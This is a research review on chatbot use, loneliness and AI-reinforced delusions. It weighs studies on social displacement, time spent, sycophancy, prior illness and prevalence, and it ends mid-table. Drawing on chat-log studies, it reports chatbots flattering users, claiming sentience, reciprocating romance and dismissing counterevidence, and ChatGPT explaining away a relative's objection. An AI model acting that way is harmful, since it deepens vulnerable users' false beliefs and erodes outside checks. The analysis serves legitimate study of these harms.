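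Zhang and colleagues argue that chatbots displace human company. In their second survey, people who were one standard deviation more engaged with chatbots spent about 0.15 standard deviations less time with others in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being. But the first survey did not ask about time with other people, so the data cannot show whether that time had fallen or whether the more engaged users had always seen few people. The two surveys do show that attachment can grow with use. Of the 331 people who were still using chatbots after a year, 173 had described their relationship with them in terms of companionship at the start, and 217 did so at the end.

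The strongest evidence comes from an experiment reported in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers randomly assigned 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day to go without AI assistants for either 14 days or one day, using software that blocked more than thirty assistants. Because the assignment was random, differences in personality or earlier friendships are unlikely to explain the results.

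Those who abstained for two weeks became less lonely than the comparison group by 0.10 standard deviations, a small effect that would move an average person from the 50th percentile of loneliness to about the 46th. They also saw more people in person and felt better supported. The gap between the groups in the number of daily social interactions widened over the two weeks. Those who abstained worked about as much as before, and their general emotional state did not change measurably.

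Most participants (84.4%) used ChatGPT most often for productivity rather than company, and only 3.2% of the collected conversations touched on relationships or personal reflection. When Zhao and colleagues asked the abstainers afterwards how their social interactions had changed, 41.5% described an improvement and 42.3% little or no change. A few (7.7%) said they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues things they would otherwise have asked AI.

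That detail is more relevant to outside ties than the loneliness scores are. If a man asks ChatGPT about his idea for a new kind of encryption instead of asking a colleague, the colleague never gets a chance to object. Chatbot use could therefore leave a person's friendships intact but still remove many of the occasions when a friend would have noticed something odd.

The experiment has some limitations. Participants knew they had given up AI, and some may have guessed what the researchers expected. Two weeks after the experiment, the difference in loneliness had grown to 0.16 standard deviations, but 76% of the abstainers answered that survey compared with 66% of the others, so the two groups may no longer have been comparable. Participants also had to be willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which probably excluded anyone who felt unable to stop. The experiment tested moderate use by ordinary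 users, and the effect on someone who talks to a chatbot for ten hours a day could be much larger.

Experiments that gave people a chatbot have not found a comparable harm. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned 183 people to either chat with the companion app Replika or play word games every day for three weeks. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, the chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness or on relationships with other people. Four weeks after the study, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the chatbot. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a four-week trial with 981 people, found no significant differences between the types of chatbot use it assigned.

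These results are compatible with the small effect that Zhao and colleagues found. With about 90 people in each group, the Replika trial could reliably detect only differences of roughly 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations or more. Habits also take time to form, so three weeks with a new app may be too short for someone to stop calling their friends. In the experiment on giving up AI, people with older ChatGPT accounts benefited more, while hours of daily use made no difference.

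### Companionship that relieves loneliness

*Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* found that using chatbots for company was associated with lower loneliness among older adults in Guangzhou, China, especially those with weak human ties. A large Japanese study cited in *When loneliness amplifies the risk of problematic emotional dependence* found that companion use was linked to greater well-being, most strongly among the loneliest people. If these associations reflect a real benefit, a warning about isolation would also flag the people who stand to benefit most.

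Within the Guangzhou sample, though, companion users who were more emotionally dependent on the chatbot were lonelier, even after the researchers adjusted for how often they used it and how many people they could turn to. Whether people depend on the chatbot or just enjoy its company therefore matters more here than how much they use it. Because the study surveyed people only once, it can't rule out that sociable people find it easier to enjoy a chatbot without coming to need it.

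*The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) found that Character.AI users who used the site for companionship had lower well-being, particularly if they used it intensively, although intensive use in general went with higher well-being. It also measured the size of each person's close network with questions adapted from the Lubben scale, a standard measure of how many friends and relatives someone sees and can rely on. People with small networks had lower well-being, as expected. The researchers found no evidence that this disadvantage was smaller among those who used the chatbot for company, which it should have been if a chatbot could stand in for missing friends.

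Both studies may be right. Older people in Guangzhou and Character.AI users, who are mostly in their twenties and thirties, differ in what they want from a chatbot and in how easily they could find other company. Yutong Zhang, who worked on the Character.AI study, calls AI companionship a "social snack" in Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds*. A chatbot may be better than no company for a housebound widow of 80, but it may replace better company for a student who could be having dinner with friends.

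A chatbot might also both reduce and increase the same person's loneliness. *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* surveyed students three times. Those who felt more supported by a chatbot at the second survey were less lonely at the third. But feeling supported also predicted more anxiety about dealing with people, which in turn predicted more loneliness. The researchers could not get results from the statistical model that would have separated changes within a person from lasting differences between people. So part of the pattern could come from students who had always been anxious around others and liked chatbots for that reason.

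Experiments offer less support for a lasting benefit. Neither the Replika trial nor Li's trial with first-year students found that a chatbot reduced loneliness more than word games or a journal did. The trials tested mostly younger people over two or three weeks, so they provide little evidence about isolated older people who talk to a chatbot for a year.

### Causes that isolation and attachment may share

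Depression could be a common cause of weak social ties and attachment to chatbots. *Depression and the use of conversational AI for companionship among college students* models depression as making students lonely, and loneliness as leading them to a chatbot. But depression also makes people cancel plans and stay in bed, where a chatbot is easier company than a friend. If depression causes both problems, treating it might do more good than finding the person new friends.

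Data from online forums also point to shared causes. *Illusions of Intimacy* (Chu, Gerard and colleagues, 2025) analysed posts from 2022 and 2023 on Reddit forums about AI companions and mapped which other forums the same people used. Of the links from the companion forums, 40.8% led to forums about mental health and 24.5% to forums about human relationships. The companion forums were also close on the map to forums associated with avoidance, compulsive behaviour and social withdrawal. They showed no consistent pattern for extroversion, which would be surprising if the typical user were simply a shy person with few friends.

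Chu and colleagues infer that these users lack traditional social support, but they did not measure anyone's support. They placed whole forums on a scale according to who posts in them, and a forum can be near the withdrawn end even if many of its members have plenty of friends. People with good support may also have less reason to post about their chatbot.

Conditions at home could also matter. *New youth study points beyond phones in New York’s mental health debate* (2026) describes an international study that linked young people's well-being more strongly to safety at home, household finances and supportive relationships than to their online habits. A teenager in an unsafe home may have both nobody to confide in and good reasons to spend the evening with a chatbot. In the Gallup survey, young people with no friendships of any kind stood out for lacking a trusted adult outside the family.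 The association remained substantial after the researchers allowed for country, age and the quality of the relationship with parents.

A trusted adult outside the family is close to what Lofland and Stark meant by an outside tie, because such a person could hear about a strange belief and say that it is strange. Gallup asked about trusted adults and AI companions in the same survey. Comparing AI companion users with and without such an adult would be a simple first test of whether having one is associated with healthier use, but the survey would need an added measure of dependence or false belief.

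### What partners and friends did

All 90 accounts from relatives, partners and others describe someone who came to harm even though a person who knew them eventually noticed, so noticing is not enough to prevent harm. But none of the 13 items on the form for these writers covers when they first noticed, what they said, or whether they had read the conversations. They may have objected early without success, or only after the user had lost a job.

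Morrin and colleagues recorded recovery in 8 of the users' own accounts and in none of the 90 accounts by others. Symptoms were continuing in 6 of the users' own accounts and 24 of those by others. Many users can only recognise the harm and write about it once they have recovered, whereas relatives can write while the user is still ill. Relatives also tend to step in when a case is severe, so even effective help would often coincide with a bad outcome. The difference in recovery therefore does not show that relatives do no good.

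A relative can help by getting the person to a doctor. Accounts by others mention a health professional only slightly more often than users' own accounts do (31.1% and 28.4%), and the same is true of hospital admission (22.2% and 20.0%). The similarity proves little, because writers may have left out a doctor they had no reason to mention.

Individual cases suggest that an objection works better when it gives the person something to check. ChatGPT explained away the objection from Brooks's brother, whereas Brooks and Joe Alary both gave up their beliefs after someone or something else had assessed the work itself. Asking Brooks to open one encrypted file with the new mathematics might have worked better than calling it nonsense. But this is a guess, because there are so few cases.

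A partner is in a harder position. Tom Millar kept his belief after his wife left, whereas the married student in Lofland and Stark's study gave up the group while his wife was still with him. Leaving is a very strong way to object, but a partner who has left is no longer around to raise other objections. Partners can also become part of the delusion. Treuer and Incze's patient believed that her husband was secretly writing the chatbot's replies, and someone who believes that is unlikely to trust her husband's opinion of the replies.

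Friends seem to have less influence on people who have chosen an AI partner. *Large Language Lovers* surveyed 43 people with AI companions and interviewed 13. Participants found changes to the chatbot, such as new models and restrictions, more disruptive to the relationship than anything their social circles did. But most participants came from online communities for people with AI companions, and anyone whose friends had talked them out of such a relationship would probably have left already.

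People who want to stop using a chatbot may turn to strangers with the same problem. Zhu, Coifman and Jin (2026), in *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse*, sorted posts from two Reddit forums about the dangers of AI and chatbot addiction. They classed 176 posts as mainly about addiction, dependence and the displacement of relationships, and 153 as mainly about relapse, recovery and support from peers or clinicians. In one post they summarise, an isolated user who had been addicted for about a year wanted to stop after the chatbot wrote something that disgusted them. A forum lets even an isolated user describe such an experience to others with similar problems. It could provide some of what an outside tie does if the person already suspects that something is wrong, but someone who is sure they have made a great discovery has no reason to visit a forum about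 addiction.

The Human Line Project could find out when relatives help by asking on its form when the writer first noticed a problem, what they did, and whether they had read the conversations. Researchers could then compare users who were in a similar state when a relative first objected, some after a week and others after three months. If the user agreed to share the chat logs, researchers could also see how the user described the first objection to the chatbot that evening and what the chatbot replied.

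## Competing predictors: time spent, chatbot behaviour and prior illness

Long hours with a chatbot, a chatbot that agrees with nearly everything, and an existing mental illness could each explain the reported cases of harm, even if life transitions and weak social ties played no part. Researchers have studied these three factors more directly than life transitions or weak ties, but the three tend to occur together. People who are already unwell use chatbots more often, and a chatbot has more chances to flatter a user in a long conversation.

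### Time spent

Brooks spent about 300 hours with ChatGPT in three weeks, or more than 14 hours a day. Anyone who did that would lose sleep and see less of other people, whatever the conversation was about, so the time itself may have caused the harm. If time alone causes harm, the subject of the conversation should matter little, whereas in the conversion model it matters a great deal.

In the best-known trial of extended use, Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic. People who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended the month lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it. They also socialised less and used it more compulsively, and all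 four results held after the researchers adjusted for each person's starting scores.

Participants chose how long to use the chatbot, though, so someone whose month went badly may have both talked to it for longer and ended up lonelier. Adjusting for loneliness on the first day does not rule this out. Dependence was also first measured after a week of use, so any attachment that formed in the first few days is included in the starting level. Each extra point of dependence at that first measurement was associated with about three-quarters of a point more at the end.

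The trial also provides an accidental test of whether time spent causes dependence. People with the expressive voice talked for an average of 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 minutes for people with text. The researchers assigned the voice at random, so the gap cannot be due to lonelier people choosing to talk more. If more time caused dependence, the voice group should have become more dependent, but the trial found no significant differences between the assigned types of use. The March 2025 version of the paper does report slightly less dependence among voice users, but in an analysis that adjusts for time spent. Because the voice itself made people talk for longer, random assignment no longer fully protects that comparison from bias. The difference in time was also very small, at less than two minutes a day.

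Loneliness fell slightly across all the groups during the month, and so did time with other people. Fang and colleagues had no comparison group without a chatbot, and they note that holidays or the season could explain both changes.

A trial from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, instead varied how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship with the user. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) used Llama-3.1-70B, a model whose internal workings outsiders can modify. They found a pattern of internal activity that produces relationship-seeking, which they could strengthen or weaken. A check with 297 people confirmed that the adjustment worked in even steps and left the model's language coherent. They then randomly assigned 2,028 British adults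 to a strength of relationship-seeking, to emotional or political topics, and to a model with or without memory of earlier conversations. Participants were asked to talk to the model for five to ten minutes each weekday for four weeks.

Since all participants had roughly the same amount of contact, this design can separate the effect of a chatbot's manner from that of the time people spend with it. It cannot show the effect of long hours, because participants talked for at most 200 minutes over four weeks, less than a quarter of Brooks's average daily use.

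Zhao and colleagues randomised the amount of use in their experiment on giving up AI assistants. They found only a small effect on loneliness, and heavier users gained no more from stopping than lighter users did. These results fit poorly with the idea that harm rises steadily with time spent.

| Trial | Assigned at random | Left to the participants |
|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | Text or voice; type of topic | How long to talk each day |
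| Kirk and colleagues | Strength of relationship-seeking; type of topic; memory or none | What to say within a short daily session |
| Zhao and colleagues | Two weeks or one day without AI assistants | How to spend the time saved |

These trials provide little evidence about extreme use. The heaviest user in the MIT trial averaged 28 minutes a day, about a thirtieth of Brooks's 14 hours, and no ethics committee would let researchers assign anyone to that much use. Very long use may be dangerous even if going from five minutes to ten is not. So far, the evidence for that consists of cases in which the person was also talking to a flattering chatbot, sleeping badly or both.

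### What the chatbots wrote

The best evidence implicating chatbot behaviour comes from chat logs. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* covers 391,562 messages from the conversations of 19 users who had reported psychological harm, many of them through the Human Line Project. The researchers wrote 28 labels, such as one for a chatbot claiming to be sentient, and used Google's Gemini 3 to apply them to every message. Gemini labelled more than 80% of the chatbots' messages as sycophantic, although a caption in the same paper gives the figure as more than 70%.

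The label covers several kinds of reply. About 65% of the chatbots' messages praised or endorsed what the user had written, 37.5% gave the user or their ideas grand significance, and 36.3% restated the user's point. Good listeners also restate what people say, so the headline figure includes some harmless replies. Gemini also applied some labels too often. When people checked a small sample, the majority agreed with its label for 15 of the 18 messages marked as affirming, but for only 4 of the 13 marked as giving the user grand significance.

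More fundamentally, the study has no logs from unharmed users, whose chatbots may have flattered them nearly as often. If so, flattery cannot explain why these 19 users came to harm. It may still be necessary for this kind of harm, but hundreds of millions of people use chatbots that flatter them, so something else may determine which of them are harmed.

All 19 users in the logs expressed romantic interest in the chatbot or close friendship with it. When a user expressed romantic interest, the odds that the chatbot did so within the next three messages were 7.4 times as high as usual, and the odds that it claimed or implied sentience were 3.9 times as high.

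Romantic messages also tended to appear in longer conversations. The researchers compared messages at the same relative point in their conversations and found that more than twice as many messages followed a romantic message as followed other messages. After claims of sentience, the remaining conversation was more than 50% longer. These differences reflect the total length of the conversations, since a message halfway through a 400-message conversation has 200 messages after it and one halfway through a 100-message conversation has 50. The calculation therefore can't show whether declarations of love keep people talking. The researchers acknowledge that the declarations may have made the conversations longer, or that long conversations may have had more time to become romantic.

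The chatbot that dismissed a user's evidence against its sentience may not have been the only one. Gemini marked 2.7% of all chatbot messages as dismissing counterevidence, and 16 of the 19 logs had at least five such messages. These counts are unreliable because the sample that people checked contained no message that met the final threshold for the label. The researchers also noticed that some of the messages Gemini marked did not mention any opposing evidence.

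Even so, that user's case shows that chatbot behaviour and outside ties partly overlap as explanations. Some of the evidence came from the user's own contacts, so a survey counting their friends would have shown no problem.

### The shared-delusion model

*Folie à deux* is a psychiatric term for a delusion that two people share and reinforce in each other. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to a person and a chatbot. The paper uses "belief" for the chatbot only as shorthand for the role it plays in the conversation. The process works roughly as follows for a man who suspects that his colleagues are talking about him.

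1. He describes his suspicion to the chatbot.
2. The chatbot, being sycophantic, tends to validate it. Its reply is fluent and confident whether or not there is any evidence.
3. He becomes surer that he is right. He also begins to see the chatbot as a friend who understands him, so he is less likely to doubt its next reply.
4. He comes back with a stronger version of the suspicion. The chatbot bases each reply on the conversation so far, so it now starts from the stronger version.
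5. He finds the chatbot easier company than other people and withdraws from them. He then has fewer chances to find out that his colleagues were discussing a football match, and the cycle continues.

Dohnány and colleagues expect isolated people to talk to chatbots more often and for longer, and they expect these conversations to isolate them further. They also expect mental illness to make this cycle more likely. People with psychosis, for instance, tend to form confident beliefs from very little evidence.

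The researchers tested the idea by having one copy of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, play a worried employee while another played the chatbot. They varied the employee's level of paranoia and gave the chatbot one of six characters, ranging from one that reinforced paranoia to one that asked questions. In more than 300 simulated conversations of ten turns, each side's paranoia increased the other's. This shows how the model responds to paranoid messages, but it is much weaker evidence about people, because none took part.

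A chatbot may help a delusion grow, or it may only echo one that would have grown anyway. People have had delusions about radio and television for generations, and those technologies often supplied the content without causing the illness. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) compared the two explanations using 390,447 messages from 19 users. The logs come from the same project as the chat-log study and largely overlap with it, so this analysis is not independent confirmation.

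An AI model first checked each message for endorsement of a delusion, and flagged 15.3% of the users' messages and 28.6% of the chatbots'. Mehta and colleagues then modelled how each flagged message changed the odds that later ones would also endorse a delusion. The effect can follow four paths: from user to chatbot, from chatbot to user, from the user to their own later messages, and from the chatbot to its own later messages.

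Each path has a strength, *β*, and a rate of decay, *λ*. A marked message raises the log-odds of another one *t* turns later by an amount proportional to *β*e^(−*λt*), so the effect halves every ln 2/*λ* turns. If another delusional message arrives before the effect of the last one has faded, the two effects add up, so a weak effect that fades slowly can matter more than a strong one that fades quickly.

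| Path | Strength (*β*) | Half-life in turns | Average effect on the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| User to chatbot | 5.68 | 0.46 | Up by about a quarter |
| Chatbot to user | 1.25 | 0.81 | Up by nearly half |
| User to own later messages | 1.01 | 2.40 | Up by nearly half |
| Chatbot to own later messages | 1.25 | 2.52 | About tripled |

The last column shows the average effect on the odds of the accumulated messages along each path, across the logs. Users had a strong but brief effect on the chatbots. The chatbots' effect on users was weaker at first but faded more slowly, and after about two more turns it was larger. Over time, the largest effect was that of the chatbots' earlier messages on their later ones. A chatbot that has called someone a prophet will probably keep doing so, because its earlier replies are part of the text it is continuing.

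If this is right, sycophancy is only part of the problem. A chatbot that has stopped flattering the user could still sustain a delusion by staying consistent with what it wrote earlier in the conversation. Brooks's case fits this reasonably well, since his belief ended after he took the theory to Gemini in a fresh chat. But Gemini was also a different model, so the fresh chat may not be what ended his belief.

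When Mehta and colleagues removed the path from chatbot to user, their model fitted the logs significantly worse. They take this as support for mutual reinforcement. The result shows that a chatbot's delusional messages help to predict the user's next ones, even after accounting for what the user had already written, but it doesn't prove that they cause them. If a user spends an evening on faster-than-light travel and the next morning on a recipe, delusional messages from both sides will cluster in the evening because of the topic. If the model doesn't account for topic, this clustering may be mistaken for influence. With so many messages, even a small effect of this kind would be statistically significant.

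The analysis also covers only people who had severe delusions. The same four paths may occur in conversations where people briefly explore a strange idea and then drop it.

An experiment with ordinary users casts doubt on the simplest version of the model, in which a chatbot's agreement automatically makes people more extreme. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,500 people a series of choices, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning, then decided, some after discussing the choice with a chatbot and others without one. The chatbot was sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Yet it brought people who leaned in opposite directions closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations. Of the 249 experts the researchers surveyed, 82% had predicted that it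 would drive them apart.

When Conlon and Schwardmann made the chatbot more sycophantic, it brought people together less, but it still did not leave them further apart than people who had no chatbot. Participants seem to have picked up useful facts and discounted some of the flattery. Those who used AI at least once a week moved closer together than the others, which suggests that experience with chatbots helps.

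These chats were brief, and the participants had little personal stake in the topics. Someone who has told a chatbot about a lost brother, or who believes they have outdone Einstein, has much more reason to accept its praise, so the experiment doesn't show that sycophancy is safe in those conversations. It does suggest that sycophancy alone isn't enough to cause harm, and that the user's illness, sleep or social contact may also matter.

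### The surge of 2025

Many of the best-known cases began in the spring and summer of 2025, soon after two changes to ChatGPT. On 10 April, OpenAI began letting it draw on all of a user's past conversations. On 25 April, the company released an update to GPT-4o, which it withdrew within days because the update was too sycophantic.

A surge like this needs a cause that affected many people at about the same time. Divorces, bereavements and house moves happen at a fairly steady rate, and people's social ties did not suddenly weaken that April. Personal circumstances therefore cannot explain why cases rose when they did, but a change in the chatbot could.

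The April update is a poor explanation by itself. Lopez dated the sharp rise in mystical chatbot characters to the start of April, about three weeks before the update. Brooks asked his question about pi on 6 May, after OpenAI had withdrawn the update. Earlier and later versions of GPT-4o may also have been sycophantic enough to cause harm. Harm was not confined to GPT-4o either. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, about 12% of the messages for which the model was known came from GPT-5, and these also contained sycophancy and delusions.

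Memory is a more interesting candidate. In Mehta and colleagues' analysis, a chatbot's own earlier messages contributed most to sustaining a delusion. Starting a new chat used to clear most of those messages. A chatbot that remembers past conversations can bring the old story into the new chat, and the user may take this to mean that the same being has returned. The logs in that analysis do not show who had memory switched on, so this is only a hypothesis. OpenAI gave the full feature to paying subscribers in April and a lighter version to free users in June. If memory increases harm, harm should have risen first among subscribers. OpenAI could check this in its records, but subscribers probably also use ChatGPT more, which could also explain an earlier rise.

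Growing use and press attention could also produce a surge. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users by July 2025, so cases would have risen even if the risk per user had stayed constant. Newspapers began to describe the phenomenon in May and June, and after that relatives knew what to call it and doctors knew to ask about it. The Human Line Project's form, the source of the 185 accounts, opened only in August. In Denmark, psychiatric notes that mention possible harm from chatbots have clearly become more frequent, and Aarhus University's *New research* attributes part of the increase to greater awareness among staff.

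It is easy to read too much into the dates of cases in hospital records from Tennessee. Bergson and colleagues found that doctors had documented 24 of their 28 cases after the release of GPT-4o in May 2024. But that period makes up 57% of the months they searched, so at a steady rate about 16 of the cases would have fallen into it anyway. Growth in chatbot use could account for much of the remaining difference.

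Even a perfect match between an update and a surge would explain only when people came to harm, not which people did. Nearly everyone who used ChatGPT that spring had much the same models, and most were fine. If the conversion model is right, people in transition still came to harm more often than people with stable lives, but no one has compared the two groups.

### Prior illness

Almost everyone who studies these cases suspects that many of the users were already ill or becoming ill. There is strong evidence that chatbot-related psychosis occurs among people with psychiatric problems, but weaker evidence on how much those problems raise the risk, because the two large hospital studies looked only at psychiatric patients.

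Most of the 28 affected patients at Vanderbilt had been treated for psychiatric problems before, although 61% were in their first psychotic episode. Bergson and colleagues report that 25 had previously taken psychiatric medication, 24 had received outpatient treatment, and 16 had been in a psychiatric hospital. The high share of first episodes is therefore not good evidence that chatbots cause psychosis in healthy people, because a first psychotic episode often follows other psychiatric problems.

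They also sorted the 28 cases by what the chatbot seemed to have done. In 18, it had amplified existing symptoms. In six, the AI had become the subject of the delusion. It appeared to have set off new symptoms in a previously well person in only three cases, and one case fitted no category. Doctors wrote the notes for treatment, not research, so the notes may leave out early symptoms or earlier chatbot use.

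None of the measures of psychiatric history distinguished these patients from the 17 who had a psychotic disorder and used chatbots harmlessly. Of the harmless users, 82% had been in a psychiatric hospital before, compared with 57% of those whose psychosis had worsened, but the groups are too small for this difference to mean much. The affected patients were, however, more often in a first episode. People may be most open to a chatbot's suggestions when strange experiences are new and they are still looking for an explanation, while those who have had several episodes may recognise another. Doctors may also take a fuller history at a first episode and so hear more about chatbots.

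The Danish study covered a larger share of a population's psychiatric care. In *Potentially harmful consequences of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot use among patients*, Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard (2026) searched the notes of the psychiatric service for the Central Denmark Region, which covers about 1.4 million people, for mentions of chatbots. PsyPost reports that, among nearly 54,000 patients, they found 181 relevant notes on 126 people. Chatbot use had possibly harmed 38 of these people, and in 11 of the 38 it had worsened delusions.

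Østergaard concludes that chatbots are risky for people with severe mental illness such as schizophrenia or bipolar disorder. This caution is sensible, but the study cannot show how much riskier chatbots are for these patients than for anyone else, because everyone in it was already a psychiatric patient. It also probably missed many cases, since it could count only those in which a doctor asked about chatbots or the patient brought them up.

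*Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences* (Buck and Maheux, 2026) provides the missing comparison with people who are not patients, using a July 2025 survey of 952 Americans aged 18 to 25. Buck and Maheux measured psychosis risk with a standard questionnaire on 21 unusual experiences and how distressing they were. A high score is a reason for a proper assessment, not a diagnosis. Of the 846 respondents who had used AI chatbots, 241 had high scores.

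| Answer | High scorers (241) | Low scorers (605) |
|---|---|---|
| Uses chatbots several times a day | 22.0% | 9.9% |
| Typically spends more than 30 minutes per session | 13.3% | 10.4% |
| Regards AI as a therapist | 46.5% | 22.0% |
| Regards AI as a friend | 50.6% | 28.9% |
| Regards AI as a romantic partner | 6.6% | 2.6% |
| Has discovered hidden truths about the world through AI | 17.8% | 3.6% |
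| Learns from AI how others are working to harm them | 17.0% | 3.1% |

All of these differences are statistically significant except the one for session length. High scorers used chatbots more often but not for noticeably longer each time, which looks more like frequent checking than long sessions. However, the survey relied on people's own estimates.

The results in the last two rows are striking but partly circular. A questionnaire about psychosis risk includes questions about suspicion and special meanings, and someone who suspects people in general is likely to agree that AI has revealed a plot. The survey also took place at a single time, so it cannot show whether chatbots made anyone more suspicious, as Buck and Maheux acknowledge.

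More than four in five high scorers did not think that AI had shown them hidden truths. Low scorers made up about a third of the people who did think so (22 of 65), because there were far more low scorers overall. Prior vulnerability predicts this belief, probably better than any life transition measured so far, but it does not explain why most vulnerable people don't hold the belief or why some less vulnerable people do.

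The survey also links illness with time spent using chatbots. If people already at risk of psychosis use chatbots more often, heavy use will be correlated with delusions even if it does no harm. Researchers who report that heavy users fare worse would need to compare people with similar psychiatric risk, but the MIT trial did not measure the risk of psychosis.

### Whether circumstances still add anything

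No study has measured illness, hours of use, chatbot behaviour, life transitions and social ties in the same people. In *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026) propose that a user's vulnerabilities and habits of use interact with features of the chatbot such as sycophancy. This mechanism is plausible but provisional, and they do not estimate how much each factor contributes.

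Psychiatrists have traditionally seen life transitions as possible triggers for psychosis. In Michigan Medicine's *AI and psychosis*, Taylor, the head of psychiatry, explains that psychosis often begins when something sets it off in a person who is already vulnerable, which can be a strong drug, a breakup or the loss of a relative, a pet or a job. On this view, a breakup would add almost nothing to the risk for most people but a good deal for a few, so a study that averaged over everyone could easily miss the effect. A better study would look within a vulnerable group. For instance, it could ask Buck and Maheux's 241 high scorers what had happened to them in the previous six months, and compare the 43 who thought they had found hidden truths with the other 198.

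There is a stronger case that outside ties add something, because none of the three rival explanations covers them. A person can be ill, online all day and constantly flattered, and still have a sister who reads the conversation and says it is nonsense. Mehta and colleagues' model contains only two speakers and four paths, so it omits anything other people say unless the user types it into the chat. Using the logs they already have, researchers could mark each message in which a user reports an outsider's doubts, then check whether the user's delusional messages become rarer over the next few turns or days. If they don't, the idea that friends hold a belief in check would look much weaker, at least for people whose delusions are already severe.

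In 16 of the same 19 logs, the user expressed isolation at least five times, and people who checked a sample of these messages mostly agreed that they were labelled correctly. But such messages made up only 1.6% of what users wrote, and anyone who writes thousands of messages may complain of loneliness five times. In 15 of the logs, the user referred at least five times to a mental illness they had been diagnosed with or believed they had, although this labelling was less accurate.

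It is impossible to tell from a single case which factors were necessary for the harm. The woman in *You're Not Crazy* who looked for her dead brother in a chatbot had diagnoses of depression, anxiety and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder. She was also grieving, taking stimulants, short of sleep and encouraged by the chatbot. She became psychotic even though she understood how language models work from her studies and her job.

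With enough people, researchers could separate these predictors statistically, but a factor that adds nothing to a prediction can still be a cause of harm. Suppose that isolation makes people more likely to spend over four hours a day with a chatbot, so that 30% of isolated users do this and 10% of others do. Suppose also that 2% of these heavy users come to harm and 0.2% of lighter users do, whether or not they are isolated. Isolated users would then come to harm almost twice as often as others (0.74% against 0.38%), but knowing that a user was isolated would not improve a prediction already based on their hours. Finding isolated users some company would still prevent some of the harm, because fewer of them would become heavy users.

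## How accurately risk factors can single out a user

If a harm is rare, nearly everyone with a risk factor for it can be unharmed, even when the factor is three times as common among harmed users as among others. The best current estimates put heightened attachment and signs of psychosis at well under 1% of users in a given week. Whether a company should act on a risk factor for such rare harms depends largely on how badly its response would affect the users it flags by mistake.

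### How common the harms are

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that around 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users show potentially heightened emotional attachment to it, and that around 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so the technology newsletter Platformer put the numbers at 1.2 million and 560,000 people.

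To make these estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed guides describing such conversations, asked mental health experts to review them, and used a system to flag conversations that matched. The guide on attachment distinguishes healthy engagement from signs of exclusive attachment at the expense of the user's relationships, well-being or obligations. The 0.15% are therefore people whose messages look like emotional dependence, which is weaker evidence than a clinical assessment. Clinicians agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time, but they were rating the chatbot's replies, so their agreement doesn't measure how well the system identifies attached users.

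OpenAI warns that the estimates may change materially and that its system has to allow some false alarms to catch enough real cases, but its post gives no error rates. If the system caught 80% of attached users and wrongly flagged one in a thousand of the others, the true share would be about 0.06%. If it caught only half of the attached users and flagged nobody wrongly, the true share would be 0.3%.

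A newer study, Anthropic's *Who's in Charge?*, found severe attachment in about one in 1,200 Claude conversations, with statements such as "I don't know who I am without you". Including moderate attachment would more than triple that figure. An AI model rated the conversations, and over 95% of its ratings that were checked fell within one level of the human rating. This is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because rating a case "severe" when a person called it moderate would count as agreement.

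| Source | What the researchers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | Weekly users with possible heightened attachment | 0.15% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Weekly users with possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% |
| *Who's in Charge?*, December 2025 | Conversations with severe attachment | 0.08% |
| *Who's in Charge?*, December 2025 | Conversations with severe dependency | 0.04% |
| *Who's in Charge?*, December 2025 | Conversations in which the user seemed to have adopted a distorted belief | 0.05% |
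| Bergson and colleagues, 2022–2026 | Mental health patients whose chatbot use had apparently worsened their psychosis | 0.013% |

A share of conversations is hard to convert into a share of people. Suppose everyone has ten conversations a week. If every conversation with severe attachment came from a different person, about 0.8% of users would be affected. If affected people showed severe attachment in all ten of their conversations, only 0.08% of users would be affected.

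The 0.013% of patients that Bergson and colleagues report agrees only superficially with OpenAI's estimates, although they write that the figures converge. The closest OpenAI figure (0.01%) is a share of messages, and OpenAI's share of users is five times as high as their share of patients. They also searched more than three years of records and could find only cases in which a doctor had written about the chatbot. The 38 possible cases of harm in the Danish hospital study come to about 0.07% of its patients, which equals OpenAI's figure for users, but that match is probably a coincidence too.

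OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes later safety work but gives no new estimate, so the 0.15% figure is still the best available for emotional dependence. It could easily be wrong by a factor of two or three. There is no comparable per-user estimate for AI-reinforced belief.

### What a single sign is worth

The frequencies in this example are assumed. Of a million users, 0.15% are affected, and 60% of the affected users and 20% of the others have been through a recent life transition. A recent transition is therefore three times as common among affected users as among unaffected users, which means its likelihood ratio is 3.

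| | Recent transition | No recent transition | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affected | 900 | 600 | 1,500 |
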